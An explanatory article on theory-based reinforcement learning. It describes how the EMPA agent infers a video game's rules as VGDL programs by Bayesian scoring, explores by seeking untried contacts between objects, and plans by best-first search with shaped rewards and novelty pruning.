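# Theory-Based Reinforcement Learning: Agents That Infer the Rules of Their World as Programs

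## What is theory-based reinforcement learning?

Theory-based reinforcement learning is a way of building artificial agents that learn a new task by working out its rules. The agent builds an explicit model of the kinds of object in its environment, how they move and affect one another, and how one wins or loses. It then runs this model as a simulation to decide what to do next. Researchers call the model a theory, a term from developmental psychology, where a long-standing school holds that children learn fast because they build and revise theories of the world around them. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name and the first full system, an agent that learns simple video games.

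One of their games, Push Boulders, is a good example of the learning they wanted to capture. They showed every game as blocks of equal size that differed only in colour, and they shuffled the colours between players so that players couldn't guess what a block was from its colour. They told players which keys worked and that each game had several levels, and asked them to try to figure out how each game worked.

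Suppose someone playing a new game presses an arrow key and one block moves. They infer that they control that block. They steer it into a red block and lose the level. On the next attempt, they push a blue block, which slides into a red one and makes it disappear. A white block vanishes on contact, with no other effect. A yellow block ends the level with a win. (In the game, these are ore, boulders, limestone and the exit.) People typically learn games like this within a few minutes, or several hundred key presses. By then they know a few short rules: red kills, blue can be pushed and destroys red, white vanishes on contact, and yellow wins. These rules still apply in the next level, which has a different layout.

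### The vocabulary

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from reward by acting, has standard terms for this situation. The state is the arrangement of the blocks at one moment, an action is a key press, and the reward is a number that the agent tries to collect, for instance 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The transition function gives the next state from the present state and the action; where chance plays a part, it gives a probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for every possible next state $s'$. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, set out the usual formal package, the Markov decision process, as five things $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$: the states, the actions, the transition function, the reward function, and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that makes the discounted total

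$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

as large as possible on average. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a win worth 1 that arrives on the hundredth step counts for about 0.37, so the agent prefers quick wins.

Reinforcement learning methods differ in whether they learn the transition function. A model-free method learns directly which actions lead to high reward in which states, and cannot predict what an action would do. A model-based method learns a world model, which predicts the results of actions, and plans by trying out sequences of actions in the model and carrying out the best one.

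The simplest kind of model is a table with one entry for each state and action. On a board of 100 squares, just the player and three identical boulders can be arranged in more than 15 million ways, and the agent would have to try every key in each arrangement. When the agent dies by touching a red block, it fills in only one entry, whereas a person concludes that red blocks kill everywhere.

That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, and the player can draw it only because of a prior, which is whatever the learner favours before it has seen any data. Here the player assumes that blocks of one colour behave alike and that the same contact has the same effect each time. Part of a learner's prior is its theory space, the set of all theories it can express. A player who could only entertain rules about touching blocks would never work out a game in which stepping on one square opens a door at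 the far end of the board, however long the game went on. But a theory space can also be too large. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2011), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, describe the ideal as a language that can compactly model every effect the agent might meet, and no others, because any spare capacity adds candidates to consider and ways to mistake accidents for laws.

### The claim from psychology

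The claim that people learn this way predates the agents. From the mid-1980s, several developmental psychologists argued that children's everyday knowledge has the form of theories and changes much as scientific theories do, a view known as the theory theory. Alison Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff set it out in a book in 1997. According to *The Impact of a Construction Play on 5- to 6-Year-Old Children’s Reasoning*, a study of children's building play, children's theories and scientific theories both represent causes, may be organised hierarchically, explain and predict regularities, and change in response to counterevidence. A child who believes that blocks balance at their midpoint can explain many towers and predict how the next one will behave, but meets counterevidence when a block with a hidden weight falls over. Such theories are also specific to particular domains. As Ahmed, Tenenbaum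 and colleagues (2025) describe in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, intuitive physics explains the motion of objects by mechanics, while intuitive psychology explains what agents do by their beliefs, utilities and plans.

Gopnik (2021), in *Causal Models and Cognitive Development*, recalls that for a long time researchers working on the theory theory could describe children's theories and how they changed, but had no computational account of how a theory forms or is replaced by another. Theory-based reinforcement learning offers one possible account, in which a theory is a program that the learner revises when its predictions fail.

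Psychologists disagree about where the process starts. In *Core systems in human cognition*, Kinzler and Spelke (2007) draw on work with infants, other primates and people of diverse cultures to argue for four early systems of knowledge, which represent inanimate objects, agents, numbers and geometrical forms. In *Science and Core Knowledge*, Carey and Spelke contrast this view with Gopnik's, which they sum up as "theories all the way down". In their view, infants begin with several distinct systems that resemble theories only in some respects. Engineers can use the finding without settling the dispute, because children have these expectations long before they first play a video game, whether they inherit them or learn them early.

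*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, by Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016; published as a journal article in 2017), made the argument that brought these ideas into AI. Its best-known example is the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by hopping across moving ice floes. In 2015 the deep Q-network, a model-free learner that maps screen pixels to the long-run value of each action, had matched or beaten people on 29 of 49 Atari games, but not on Frostbite. It scored less than a tenth of the human level after 924 hours of play, while the professional gamer used for comparison had practiced for about two hours. Improved versions eventually reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score, but one of them was at 19% after 116 hours and close to random play after two. Two of the paper's authors watched about two minutes of expert play on video and matched or passed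 the gamer's average within 15 to 20 minutes.

These figures describe the networks of 2015 and 2016, and the authors' own test was informal. The article's second observation depends less on speed. Lake and colleagues list other goals for a Frostbite player: get the lowest possible score, touch every ice floe exactly once, or finish each level at the last possible moment. A person can switch to any of these immediately. The network had learned which moves raise the score but had no separate model of the game to reuse, so it would need substantial retraining for each new goal.

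One reviewer objected that the contest was unfair, since people come to Frostbite after years of related problems and the network starts with nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that a machine that is to learn like a person must also bring rich prior knowledge, and that the research problem is to find out what form that knowledge takes. The reply is fair, but it means that the comparison is good evidence that prior knowledge matters a great deal and only weak evidence that this knowledge takes the form of theories, a step that Lake and colleagues offer as speculation. Push Boulders removes some of people's advantage by showing objects as coloured blocks, so a player cannot guess from a picture that a key opens a door. Players still bring general assumptions about objects, contact and goals, which theory-based agents try to copy.

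### Three commitments

Tsividis and colleagues make three commitments about how an agent should learn. The first is that the agent must model its world as an explicit causal theory, made of laws about classes of object and written in a notation that a computer can run. The index card for Push Boulders would qualify once someone wrote it as a program. Together with a level's starting layout, such a program defines a complete Markov decision process, because it determines what happens after each key press and what counts as winning.

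Exploration should then aim to fill the gaps in the theory. Many reinforcement learners explore by pressing a random key now and then, and otherwise follow their current best guess. If the player must push a boulder into the ore before any path to the exit opens, random keys may take a very long time to produce a win. A theory-based agent can instead list the pairs of colours it has never seen touch and plan a route just to make them touch.

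Finally, the agent plans by simulation, running its theory forward before it moves. It finds that the short path ends on a red block, while the longer one, where it pushes a boulder ahead, reaches the exit. It has nothing to relearn on a new level as long as the objects are familiar. A new goal changes only what the search looks for. Tsividis and colleagues point out that their agent could in principle pursue goals like those on the Frostbite list, such as losing as quickly as possible.

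Later work has kept the explicit theory and the planning, with looser requirements for exploration. Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, define the field by its use of an explicit, program-like model and search algorithms that plan with it. They say such systems need not rely on random exploration, because they try to uncover causal relations missing from the model. Yet the agent they build on starts each new task with a few random actions to gather data for its initially empty model.

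Agents with neural world models can also plan by simulation. MuZero, a 2020 system from DeepMind, learned a compressed model of how its games unfold, planned with it, and outperformed model-free rivals on Atari. Theory-based agents differ in what their model contains. A program can state "red kills" in one line, whereas in a network whatever corresponds to that rule is spread across numerical weights that also serve other predictions. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a neural model generalises less well, because it has no explicit laws of interaction that would hold for any layout. They also conclude that it is harder to correct than a program, in which the learner can change one part after a single surprising observation and leave the rest alone.

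The researchers who make this argument build theory-based agents themselves, and they qualify it. Ahmed and colleagues grant that existing model-based learners do well on tasks that demand motor skill and precise timing, but find them weak at conceptually hard games that require long exploration. Tsividis and colleagues say that systems with less built-in structure might reach similar performance. The distinction is also more than one between neural networks and symbolic programs, since by 2016 two neural systems, the Interaction Network and the Neural Physics Engine, already represented separate objects and the relations between pairs of them. Kansky and colleagues, comparing these with their own system, note that the neural systems cannot reason backward from a goal through the chain of causes that would bring it about. A theory therefore needs both object-based inputs and laws in a form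 that the agent can inspect and search.

### Ancestors and descendants

Several earlier lines of work included parts of this approach. *Generalizing Plans to New Environments in Relational MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2003) described the behavior of each class of unit in a strategy game once, so values computed on some scenarios carried over to larger ones, but the designers supplied the dynamics. In *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008), the agent learned the dynamics. The test case was a taxi driving around a small grid, where a wall blocks the taxi in the same way wherever it stands. If the taxi moves one square east both with a wall to its west and without one, the algorithm drops the western wall from the conditions for moving east. The algorithm also treats any move it cannot yet predict as if it led to the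 maximum reward, so the agent seeks out those moves, an early relative of exploration aimed at gaps in the agent's knowledge.

Pasula and colleagues' algorithm learned probabilistic rules in a simulated world where piles of blocks topple and the gripper sometimes fails, and it could define new concepts such as the height of a stack. Schema Networks, developed by Kansky and colleagues, learned local rules of cause and effect and planned backward from a desired outcome. After training on the standard version of the game Breakout, the system played altered versions with no further training. Tsividis and colleagues name the object-oriented, relational and rule-based work as their inspiration. They added a richer set of concepts from psychology, including agents with goals of their own, and used one theory for both exploring and planning.

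Their agent, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent, 2021), writes its theories in a small language for arcade games and weighs candidate theories by how well they explain what it has seen. TheoryCoder, which Ahmed and colleagues introduced in 2025, has a large language model write the theory as a Python program, and plans with abstract actions such as "open door" that human engineers supplied. In TheoryCoder-2 (2026), the language model writes the abstract actions as well. Related agents come from research on program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit given data. One of them, WorldCoder, also has a language model write the transition function in Python and then plans with it, but has no layer of abstract actions. The two groups are not sharply separated: Ahmed and colleagues cite WorldCoder among the theory-based systems in their introduction, then compare their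 own system against it in their experiments.

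## How can an agent infer the rules of a game as a program?

EMPA's theories are short programs in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). Schaul originally built the language for writing games that test general-purpose learning systems (*A Video Game Description Language for Model-based or Interactive Learning*, 2013). A workshop at Schloss Dagstuhl had proposed generating large numbers of varied games for such tests, which called for a notation in which a new game takes only a few lines. Schaul's simplified versions of Space Invaders, Pac-Man and Frogger each fit in 40 lines or fewer because the language supplies ready-made parts, which Schaul calls an ontology. These parts define how objects can move and what can happen when two objects collide. The author of a game picks parts and assigns them to coloured squares.

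Tsividis and colleagues run this process backwards. Their agent watches a game and looks for the description that would produce it. (Their paper circulated as a preprint from 2021; Gershman Lab's *Working papers* gives its publication as 2026, in *Philosophical Transactions A*.)

### A game as three lists

A theory in EMPA's version of VGDL consists of a list of object classes, a list of interactions and a list of end conditions. Here is a small game with a locked door, loosely based on Schaul's example and written in a slightly simplified notation:

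```
OBJECT CLASSES
  avatar    moves one square per arrow key
  wall      Immovable
  key       Immovable
  door      Immovable
  spider    Random,  speed 1
  dart      Missile, speed 1, orientation right

INTERACTIONS     (class affected, class responsible > effect)
  avatar  wall    >  stepBack
  spider  wall    >  stepBack
  dart    wall    >  reverseDirection
  avatar  spider  >  destroy
  avatar  dart    >  destroy
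  key     avatar  >  collectResource
  avatar  door    >  stepBack    if keys held <  1
  door    avatar  >  destroy     if keys held >= 1

END CONDITIONS
  WIN   if count(door)   == 0
  LOSE  if count(avatar) == 0
```

The names are for the reader. EMPA identifies objects only by colour, so its version of the win condition would refer to the number of blue blocks.

The first list gives each class a motion type and its settings. Objects of a class may stay still, wander at random, chase or avoid another class, or fly like a projectile. In Perez-Liebana's *VGDL and the GVGAI Framework*, a Missile travels in a straight line forever at a speed measured in squares per step, so a car driving steadily along a road is also a Missile. One class is always the avatar, which the player controls.

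The second list contains the rules for what happens when two objects touch. According to *Planning from video game descriptions* (2021), the first class in a rule receives the main effect and the second causes it, so `avatar dart > destroy` kills the player and leaves the dart flying. EMPA considers 14 effects, including stepBack, which returns an object to its previous square, and others that push an object, pick it up, teleport it, clone it or turn it into something else. The first lesson of Push Boulders, "red kills", is written as `avatar ore > destroy`.

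A rule may also have a condition, which can depend only on whether the avatar has fewer than N or at least N of some item. Items include health points as well as keys.

Apart from the ordinary motion of objects, nothing changes in such a game unless two of them touch. Tsividis and colleagues liken this to the intuitive principle that there is no action at a distance. Counters let a designer build more complex rules from these contacts. In Frogs, their version of Frogger, the player drowns in water but can ride across it on a floating log. Each rule involves only two objects. Touching a log adds two units of a resource called "safety", touching water removes one, and water kills a player who has too little safety.

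End conditions are simpler still. EMPA considers only those in which the number of objects in some class reaches zero, such as no diamonds left or no avatar left. Tsividis and colleagues say that this covers almost all of their games. The exceptions include Jaws and Survive Zombies, which the player wins by staying alive for 500 steps, a condition that EMPA cannot represent.

### Scoring a theory against what happened

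Many descriptions could lie behind the same few seconds of play, so EMPA needs a way to rank them. It uses Bayes' rule. Let $\theta$ stand for a theory and $D$ for the record of play so far, meaning every state that the agent has seen, with its own actions taken as given. Then

$$P(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; P(D \mid \theta)\; P(\theta).$$

On the right, $P(\theta)$ is the prior, and the factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that the game would have unfolded as it did if $\theta$ were its true description. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that all theories' values sum to 1 gives the posterior, the probability of the theory given the evidence.

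A separate score for every complete theory would be hopeless, because the number of theories is astronomical. The way a VGDL game runs provides a shortcut. At each step, the game engine first works out where every object would go under its motion type. An object whose target square is empty moves there. Where objects run into each other, the engine looks up the interaction rules for the two classes and applies the effects. Last, it checks the end conditions against whatever is left on the board. Each stage uses a different list, so the likelihood splits into three factors per step:

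$$P(D \mid \theta) = P(s_0)\,\prod_{t=1}^{T}\; O_t(\theta_O)\; I_t(\theta_I)\; G_t(\theta_G)$$

Here $s_0$ is the starting state, and $\theta_O$, $\theta_I$ and $\theta_G$ are the theory's lists of object classes, interactions and end conditions. For step $t$, $O_t$ is the probability of the moves made by objects not involved in a collision, $I_t$ is the probability of the collisions and their effects, and $G_t$ is the probability of the game's status (won, lost or still going). $O_t$ and $I_t$ depend on the previous state and the action, while $G_t$ depends on what is then left on the board.

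No factor contains more than one list. Since EMPA also starts with a uniform prior, in which every theory is equally probable, the posterior splits in the same way, and the agent can revise its beliefs about spiders without changing its beliefs about doors. With ten classes and, say, 20 possible motion types for each, there are about ten trillion ways to assign a type to every class, but the agent needs only 200 scores because it can take the classes one at a time. The split works only because EMPA sees the whole board. If some collisions happened out of sight, an object that suddenly changed direction might have bounced off something or might simply move that way, and the agent would have to consider the two lists together.

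The factor for freely moving objects is the product, over those objects, of the probability that each object's motion type gives to the square where it ended up. The end-condition factor is 1 if the theory's conditions give the game's actual status and 0 otherwise.

The interaction factor lies between these two in strictness:

$$I_t(\theta_I) = \begin{cases} 1-\epsilon & \text{if the rules explain every event at step } t \text{ and no expected event is missing}\\ \epsilon & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

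where $\epsilon$ is a small error probability. An event, such as the door destroying itself when the avatar touches it, counts as explained if the theory has a rule with the same two classes and the same effect, and the rule's condition holds at that moment. The second requirement is that whenever one event occurs between two classes, all the theory's other rules for those classes must take effect as well, provided their conditions hold. Without it, a theory could do perfectly by listing every possible effect for every pair, since it would then have a rule for anything that happened.

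The rules are thus nearly deterministic. A theory that gets a collision wrong loses a lot of probability, but it is not ruled out, as it would be if $\epsilon$ were zero. However, the agent cannot use $\epsilon$ to represent a rule that works seven times out of ten. EMPA would treat that rule's failures as repeated errors.

In 2026, Ahmed and colleagues described EMPA as slow because its inference takes a lot of computation. In the original paper, Tsividis and colleagues instead discuss the speed of the game engine on which the agent simulates its plans. They had not tuned this engine for speed, it slowed down considerably when a game had many objects or rules, and they allowed the agent up to 24 hours of computing per game.

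### A missile or a random walker?

Suppose an orange block moves one square to the right on three steps in a row, through open space. One theory is that it is a missile with speed 1, heading right. Another is that it is a random walker, which at each step stays put or moves one square up, down, left or right, each with equal probability.

The missile theory gives each of the three moves probability 1, so its likelihood is 1. The random walker could also have done this, but only with probability $\tfrac15 \times \tfrac15 \times \tfrac15 = \tfrac{1}{125}$. If these were the only two candidates and had equal priors, the posterior probability of the missile would be

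$$\frac{1}{1 + \frac{1}{125}} = \frac{125}{126} \approx 0.992.$$

The missile theory's posterior probability would have been 5/6 after one step and 25/26 after two. The uniform prior favors neither theory. The missile theory becomes more probable because at each step it assigned all its probability to the square where the block went, while the walker theory divided its probability among five squares.

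In practice there are more candidates. The first step rules out a missile heading left, a missile with speed 2 and an object that never moves, since each assigned probability 0 to the observed square. A chaser whose target is to the right may still fit after all three steps, and the agent can't distinguish it from a missile until the target moves. EMPA therefore keeps a probability for every motion type and setting of every class, and updates them all at each step.

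Objects of the same colour share a class, so EMPA can combine the evidence from all of them. Four orange blocks that all move right for three steps provide twelve observations, which make the odds against the random walker $5^{12}$ to 1, or about 244 million to 1. EMPA can therefore learn motion types mostly by watching. It stands still for the first 15 steps of a new game, which is long enough to identify the motion type of anything that moves in a regular way.

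If the orange block hits a wall on the fourth step and reverses, the missile theory does not become less likely. EMPA can attribute the reversal to the collision and record in its interaction list that walls reverse orange blocks. If the block had reversed in open space, the missile theory's probability would have dropped to 0, leaving only the walker theory.

### The locked door

Interaction rules usually need less evidence, and one contact is often enough. When the avatar touches a grey block and bounces back, EMPA adds the rule `avatar grey > stepBack` and predicts the same result for every grey block. Suppose the avatar bounces off grey blocks twice more, then picks up a yellow block and touches a grey one again. This time the grey block disappears and the level ends with a win.

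The following table compares three theories about grey blocks, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.01 for illustration.

| Theory | Three contacts without a yellow item | One contact with a yellow item | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey always blocks | 0.99³ | 0.01 | 0.0097 |
| Grey always opens | 0.01³ | 0.99 | 0.000001 |
| Grey blocks, but opens for an avatar with at least one yellow item | 0.99³ | 0.99 | 0.96 |

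A single surprising contact makes the conditional theory $(1-\epsilon)/\epsilon = 99$ times as likely as the simple rule the agent believed a moment before.

The table gives the right idea of the scoring, but EMPA keeps only the single most probable set of interaction rules instead of comparing several. When an event contradicts a rule in that set, the agent assumes that the rule depends on something it had overlooked, and adds the smallest condition that would account for the exception. It has few conditions to choose from, because in the version of VGDL used for EMPA a conditional rule can depend only on having at least one unit of an item or on having as many as the avatar can carry. "At least one key" is therefore available immediately. In one of the study's Zelda variants, a door requires three keys. A player with one key still bounces off that door, which rules out "at least one" and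 leaves "as many as the avatar can carry".

This step also adds a preference for simplicity. EMPA's uniform prior gives simple and complex theories equal probability, but in practice EMPA starts with unconditional rules and complicates them only when it has to, and then as little as possible.

An agent that keeps only one set of rules can commit to it too early. If the avatar had picked up both a yellow and a purple block between its two visits to the door, the evidence would not show which was the key, but EMPA would still have to adopt some condition and wait for a later failure to correct it. Its exploration reduces this risk, because it tries to touch every class of object again whenever the avatar's possessions change. In a run of Zelda that Tsividis and colleagues trace, EMPA needed a few hundred steps to pick up the key, and about another hundred to establish that the key affected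 only the door.

EMPA treats end conditions more cautiously than interactions. When the level ends with a win, no yellow or grey blocks are left. The game had continued after the avatar picked up the yellow block, a step that had probability 0 under the theory that clearing yellow blocks wins. Only clearing the grey blocks remains as an explanation. Some cases stay ambiguous, such as when a box and a hole vanish together at the moment of victory and both counts reach zero. EMPA keeps every explanation that still fits, and its planner tries to satisfy them all at once.

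### What EMPA is told in advance

The largest piece of knowledge built into EMPA is the theory space itself. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which compares language models with EMPA, notes that EMPA has access to "a hand-coded ontology of game mechanics". EMPA has to learn whether orange blocks are missiles, but it already knows that missiles are a possible type of object. Its designers also built in the assumptions that contact causes all events and that objects of the same class always behave alike. The test games, like EMPA's theories, are VGDL programs, so with few exceptions EMPA can express the correct theory.

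Within that space, Tsividis and colleagues make some further simplifications:

- EMPA receives a symbolic state, meaning a list of the objects with their classes and positions, instead of an image. The list also includes the interactions that take place.
- It knows from the start which object is the avatar, what kind of avatar it is (whether it can shoot, for instance) and what projectile it fires, if any.
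- It knows which objects are walls and that they don't move. It still has to discover that they block the way.
- Its prior over theories is uniform, so it has no sense of what games are usually like. People expect a game to have one way of winning and exploit the first one they find, while EMPA may go on looking for others.

Including interactions in the input probably helps EMPA more than anything else on this list. People playing the same games see a boulder change position and must work out that they pushed it, whereas EMPA receives the push as an observed event between two known objects. It only has to learn that the event will recur for the whole class, and under which conditions. This largely explains why EMPA can learn a rule from one contact.

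By comparison, the head start on the avatar and the walls looks small. Tsividis and colleagues say that their inference method could learn both, though it would have to consider more candidates and do more computation early in each game. A simple calculation supports this for the walls. If a level has 80 wall blocks and none moves on the first step, a theory that makes them random walkers gives this a probability of $(1/5)^{80}$, or roughly $10^{-56}$. The avatar would take a little longer to learn, since the agent would have to press some keys and see which block responds.

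## How does the agent use its theory to explore and plan?

EMPA can learn how objects move by watching a game for a few seconds. But it usually has to act to learn what happens when the avatar touches a door, or what ends the level, because these events may never occur unless the agent causes them. It explores with the same planner that it later uses to win. It sets a goal, such as touching the door, and searches its simulated version of the game for key presses that achieve it.

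### Why random key presses fail

The common alternative, pressing a random key now and then, is called ε-greedy exploration, after the small probability ε of a random action. (This ε has nothing to do with the error probability in EMPA's likelihood.) Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, show how badly this can go with a game about a boat. The boat starts in the top-left corner of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Each move takes it down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom-right corner holds treasure or a bomb, and the boat reaches it only by going right every time. A player who chooses at random gets there with probability $(1/2)^N$. With 50 rows, that means waiting about $2^{50}$ episodes, or roughly $10^{15}$. (The paper says "over a quintillion", which is about a thousand times too many.)

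Some agents experiment only when the next action will itself reveal something. Osband and colleagues call this myopic exploration, and it fails here too. Once such an agent knows which key means "right" in the first square, it learns nothing by pressing that key again and receives a small penalty, so it never gets to the squares where it would learn more. The game requires deep exploration, in which the agent takes several uninformative steps to reach an informative one. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure, and goes right whenever it knows how, learns the best policy within $N$ episodes.

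EMPA's exploration is deep in the sense that it will walk across a whole board to touch something new. Fetching a key and carrying it to a door has the same structure.

### What one contact can teach

Lindley proposed a standard measure of what an experiment is worth in 1956, according to *Optimal experimental design* (2024). It starts from entropy, which measures how uncertain the agent is about the theory $\theta$:

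$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\,\log_2 P(\theta).$$

Entropy is 0 when one theory has all the probability, and 1 bit when two theories are equally probable. The expected information gain of an experiment $\xi$ is the average drop in entropy over its possible outcomes $y$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H(\theta \mid y, \xi)\big].$$

A single outcome can leave the agent less certain than before, but the average drop is never negative. The same quantity has a second form, which *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) describes as the expected reduction in predictive uncertainty from learning $\theta$:

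$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = H(y \mid \xi) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid \theta, \xi)\big].$$

The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the true theory. Suppose the agent already knows that a spider is a random walker. The spider's next move is uncertain by $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits, but knowing the true theory would not help predict it, so the agent learns nothing by watching another step. An agent that sought out whatever it could not predict might keep watching the spider indefinitely.

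Contacts are different, because EMPA's interaction rules are nearly deterministic. If the agent knew the true theory, it could predict the result of a contact almost perfectly, so the second term is close to zero and the gain is about equal to the agent's current uncertainty. If a pair of classes has exactly one of EMPA's 14 effects, all equally probable, the first contact gives $\log_2 14 \approx 3.8$ bits and the second almost nothing. Since the prior is uniform, the agent is equally uncertain about all untouched pairs, so EMPA can skip the calculation and set a contact goal for every pair of classes that it has not yet seen touch. A game with ten classes has 45 pairs, though some, like a key and a door that both stand still, may never meet.

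EMPA explores end conditions in a similar way. It only considers end conditions in which the number of objects in some class reaches zero. All its theories therefore predict that the game continues as long as every class has at least one member, and the agent learns nothing from seeing the game continue. So whenever EMPA discovers it can reduce the number of objects in a class, it adds a goal of bringing that number to zero.

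When a rule depends on what the avatar carries, one contact is not enough to learn it. For example, bouncing off a door without a key doesn't show what happens when the avatar has one. EMPA therefore resets the contact goals between the avatar and all other classes whenever the avatar's inventory changes. Most of the repeated contacts will show nothing new, but resetting the goals ensures that the agent tries the key on the door even though it doesn't know what keys are for.

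Tsividis and colleagues present these goals as a substitute for the search an ideal agent would do, which would cover whole sequences of actions to find the one with the highest expected information gain. EMPA pursues whichever contact its planner reaches first, without evaluating which contact would make the most others possible.

A newer agent measures its ignorance in finer steps. Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, built a system in which a language model writes the theory in Python, and tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark whose games come without instructions. For each combination of object type, action and context, the system counts the effects it has seen and assigns the priority

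$$1 - \frac{s}{n+1},$$

where $n$ is the number of observations and $s$ is the count of the most common effect. An untried combination scores 1, and one that has given the same result nine times scores 0.1. If ten observations split six to four, the score is 0.45. The games are deterministic, so a split suggests that the theory is missing some condition. By comparison, EMPA's priority for a contact drops from 1 to 0 after a single observation, and returns to 1 when the inventory changes.

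Courtis and colleagues compared three versions of their agent, each with 400 actions per game. They used Relative Human Action Efficiency, a score that combines levels completed with actions used relative to a human baseline. The full agent scored 66 out of 100. A version without the priorities scored 53, and a version that also replaced one plan in ten with a move towards a random object scored 39. The second version is a strong comparison because a capable language model still chose its experiments.

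In longer runs, the guided and unguided agents completed different numbers of levels in nine games. In those games, the guided agent found 920 distinct effects and the unguided agent found 449. That gap overstates the benefit of guidance, because the guided agent completed 60 levels and the unguided agent 27, and later levels introduce new mechanics. The unguided agent's theories covered 96% of the effects it saw, so it had much more trouble finding effects than modelling them.

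### Scoring imagined states

To plan, EMPA runs its most probable theory as a simulator and does a best-first search. It simulates each available action (the arrow keys, the space bar, or waiting) from the present state and adds the resulting states to a list. It then repeatedly takes the highest-scoring state off the list and simulates every action from there. With six actions there are about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ different sequences of 20 steps, so EMPA can simulate only a tiny fraction of them and uses the score to choose which.

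EMPA scores a state $s$ under theory $\theta$ as the sum of three rewards that the agent generates for itself:

$$V = R_{\text{goal}} + R_{\text{sub}} + R_{\text{grad}}.$$

The goal reward $R_{\text{goal}}$ is effectively $+\infty$ for a win, $-\infty$ for a loss and 0 for everything else. It cannot guide a search by itself, because almost all states the planner simulates score 0.

The subgoal reward gives credit for partial progress:

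$$R_{\text{sub}} = \rho \sum_{g} \frac{N_g - |c_g|}{|c_g|^2}\,(-1)^{[g=\text{Win}]}, \qquad \rho = 100.$$

The sum runs over the theory's end conditions $g$. Here $|c_g|$ is the number of objects of the relevant class now on the board, and $N_g$ is the number that triggers the condition, which is always 0 in EMPA. The last factor is $-1$ for a win condition and $+1$ for a loss condition. With $n$ objects left, a win condition therefore contributes $100/n$ and a loss condition $-100/n$. If the player wins by collecting all the diamonds, the reward rises with each diamond collected. If the player loses when all their bases are gone, the reward falls with each base destroyed.

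Nothing in this term changes while the avatar walks from one diamond to the next. The goal-gradient reward covers that stretch:

$$R_{\text{grad}} = \sum_{g} \frac{d_{\min}(c'_g, c_g)}{|c_g|^2}\,(-1)^{[g=\text{Win}]}.$$

Here $c'_g$ is a class that can remove objects of class $c_g$, and $d_{\min}$ is the distance between the closest members of the two classes. In the diamond game $c'_g$ is the avatar, so the term equals $-d/n^2$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest diamond. The planner finds $c'_g$ by looking through the theory's interaction rules for a class that destroys, picks up or transforms diamonds.

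| Diamonds left | Subgoal reward | Gain from one step towards the nearest diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |

The gains in the last column are small, but they only have to rank states that are otherwise equal. With four diamonds left and the nearest one eight squares away, the distance term is $-0.5$. Moving one step closer raises it to $-0.44$, so the search continues from the closer state.

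The subgoal reward needs a weight of 100 because picking up a diamond makes the distance term worse. The nearest remaining diamond is then farther away. Suppose two diamonds are left, one next to the avatar and the other 12 squares away. Taking the first raises the subgoal reward by 50 and worsens the distance term by about 12, so the score rises. With a weight of 1, the same move would add only 0.5 to the subgoal reward, so the best-scoring state would be to stand beside the diamond without taking it. With a weight of 100, taking a diamond raises the score as long as the next one is less than about 50 squares away, and the boards are only a couple of dozen squares wide.

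The formula also gives more reward for progress on goals that are closer to completion. In the game Explore/Exploit, the player wins by collecting all the gems of any one colour. If two red gems and six blue ones are left, and the theory includes both win conditions, collecting a red gem adds 50 to the subgoal reward and collecting a blue one adds about 3.

Contact goals have the same kind of distance terms, so the planner can steer the agent towards an object it has never touched, just as it can towards a diamond.

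### Pruning

Even a well-guided search can waste time on states that hardly differ from each other. EMPA limits this with Iterative Width, a method that Lipovetzky and Geffner introduced in 2012 (*Planning for Novelty*, 2021). The planner describes each state by simple facts called atoms, such as "this boulder is on that square" or "this diamond is gone". It records every atom that has been true so far in the current search and discards any new state that adds none.

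A player and three identical boulders can be arranged on 100 squares in 15 million ways, but these arrangements involve only about 700 atoms: 300 for the boulders' positions, 400 for the avatar's (its atoms include the direction it faces), and a few for which objects still exist. Each surviving state must add at least one new atom, so the search keeps at most about 700 states. According to *Width-Based Planning for General Video-Game Playing*, breadth-first search takes time exponential in the number of atoms, and with this pruning the time is linear.

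The pruning can also discard the solution. Suppose the planner has already simulated the avatar on every square near the door, facing every way, before it simulates picking up the key. It keeps the pickup because "the key is gone" is a new atom. It then cuts off the walk back to the door, which adds no new atom, even though the avatar needs to bring the key there. Another version of the method also keeps states that add a new pair of atoms, and *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) notes that pairs are enough for most problems with a single goal. However, the planner then has far more to track, since 700 atoms make about 250,000 pairs.

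EMPA can avoid the problem by stopping at subgoals. If a plan ends when the avatar picks up the key, the agent carries it out and then starts a new search with an empty table, so every square on the way to the door is new again. This works only when the subproblems can be solved separately. *Sketch Decompositions for Classical Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that subproblems can be very hard or have no solution. In Sokoban, for example, pushing one box into a hole is a subgoal, but the planner may reach it by a route that leaves the next box stuck.

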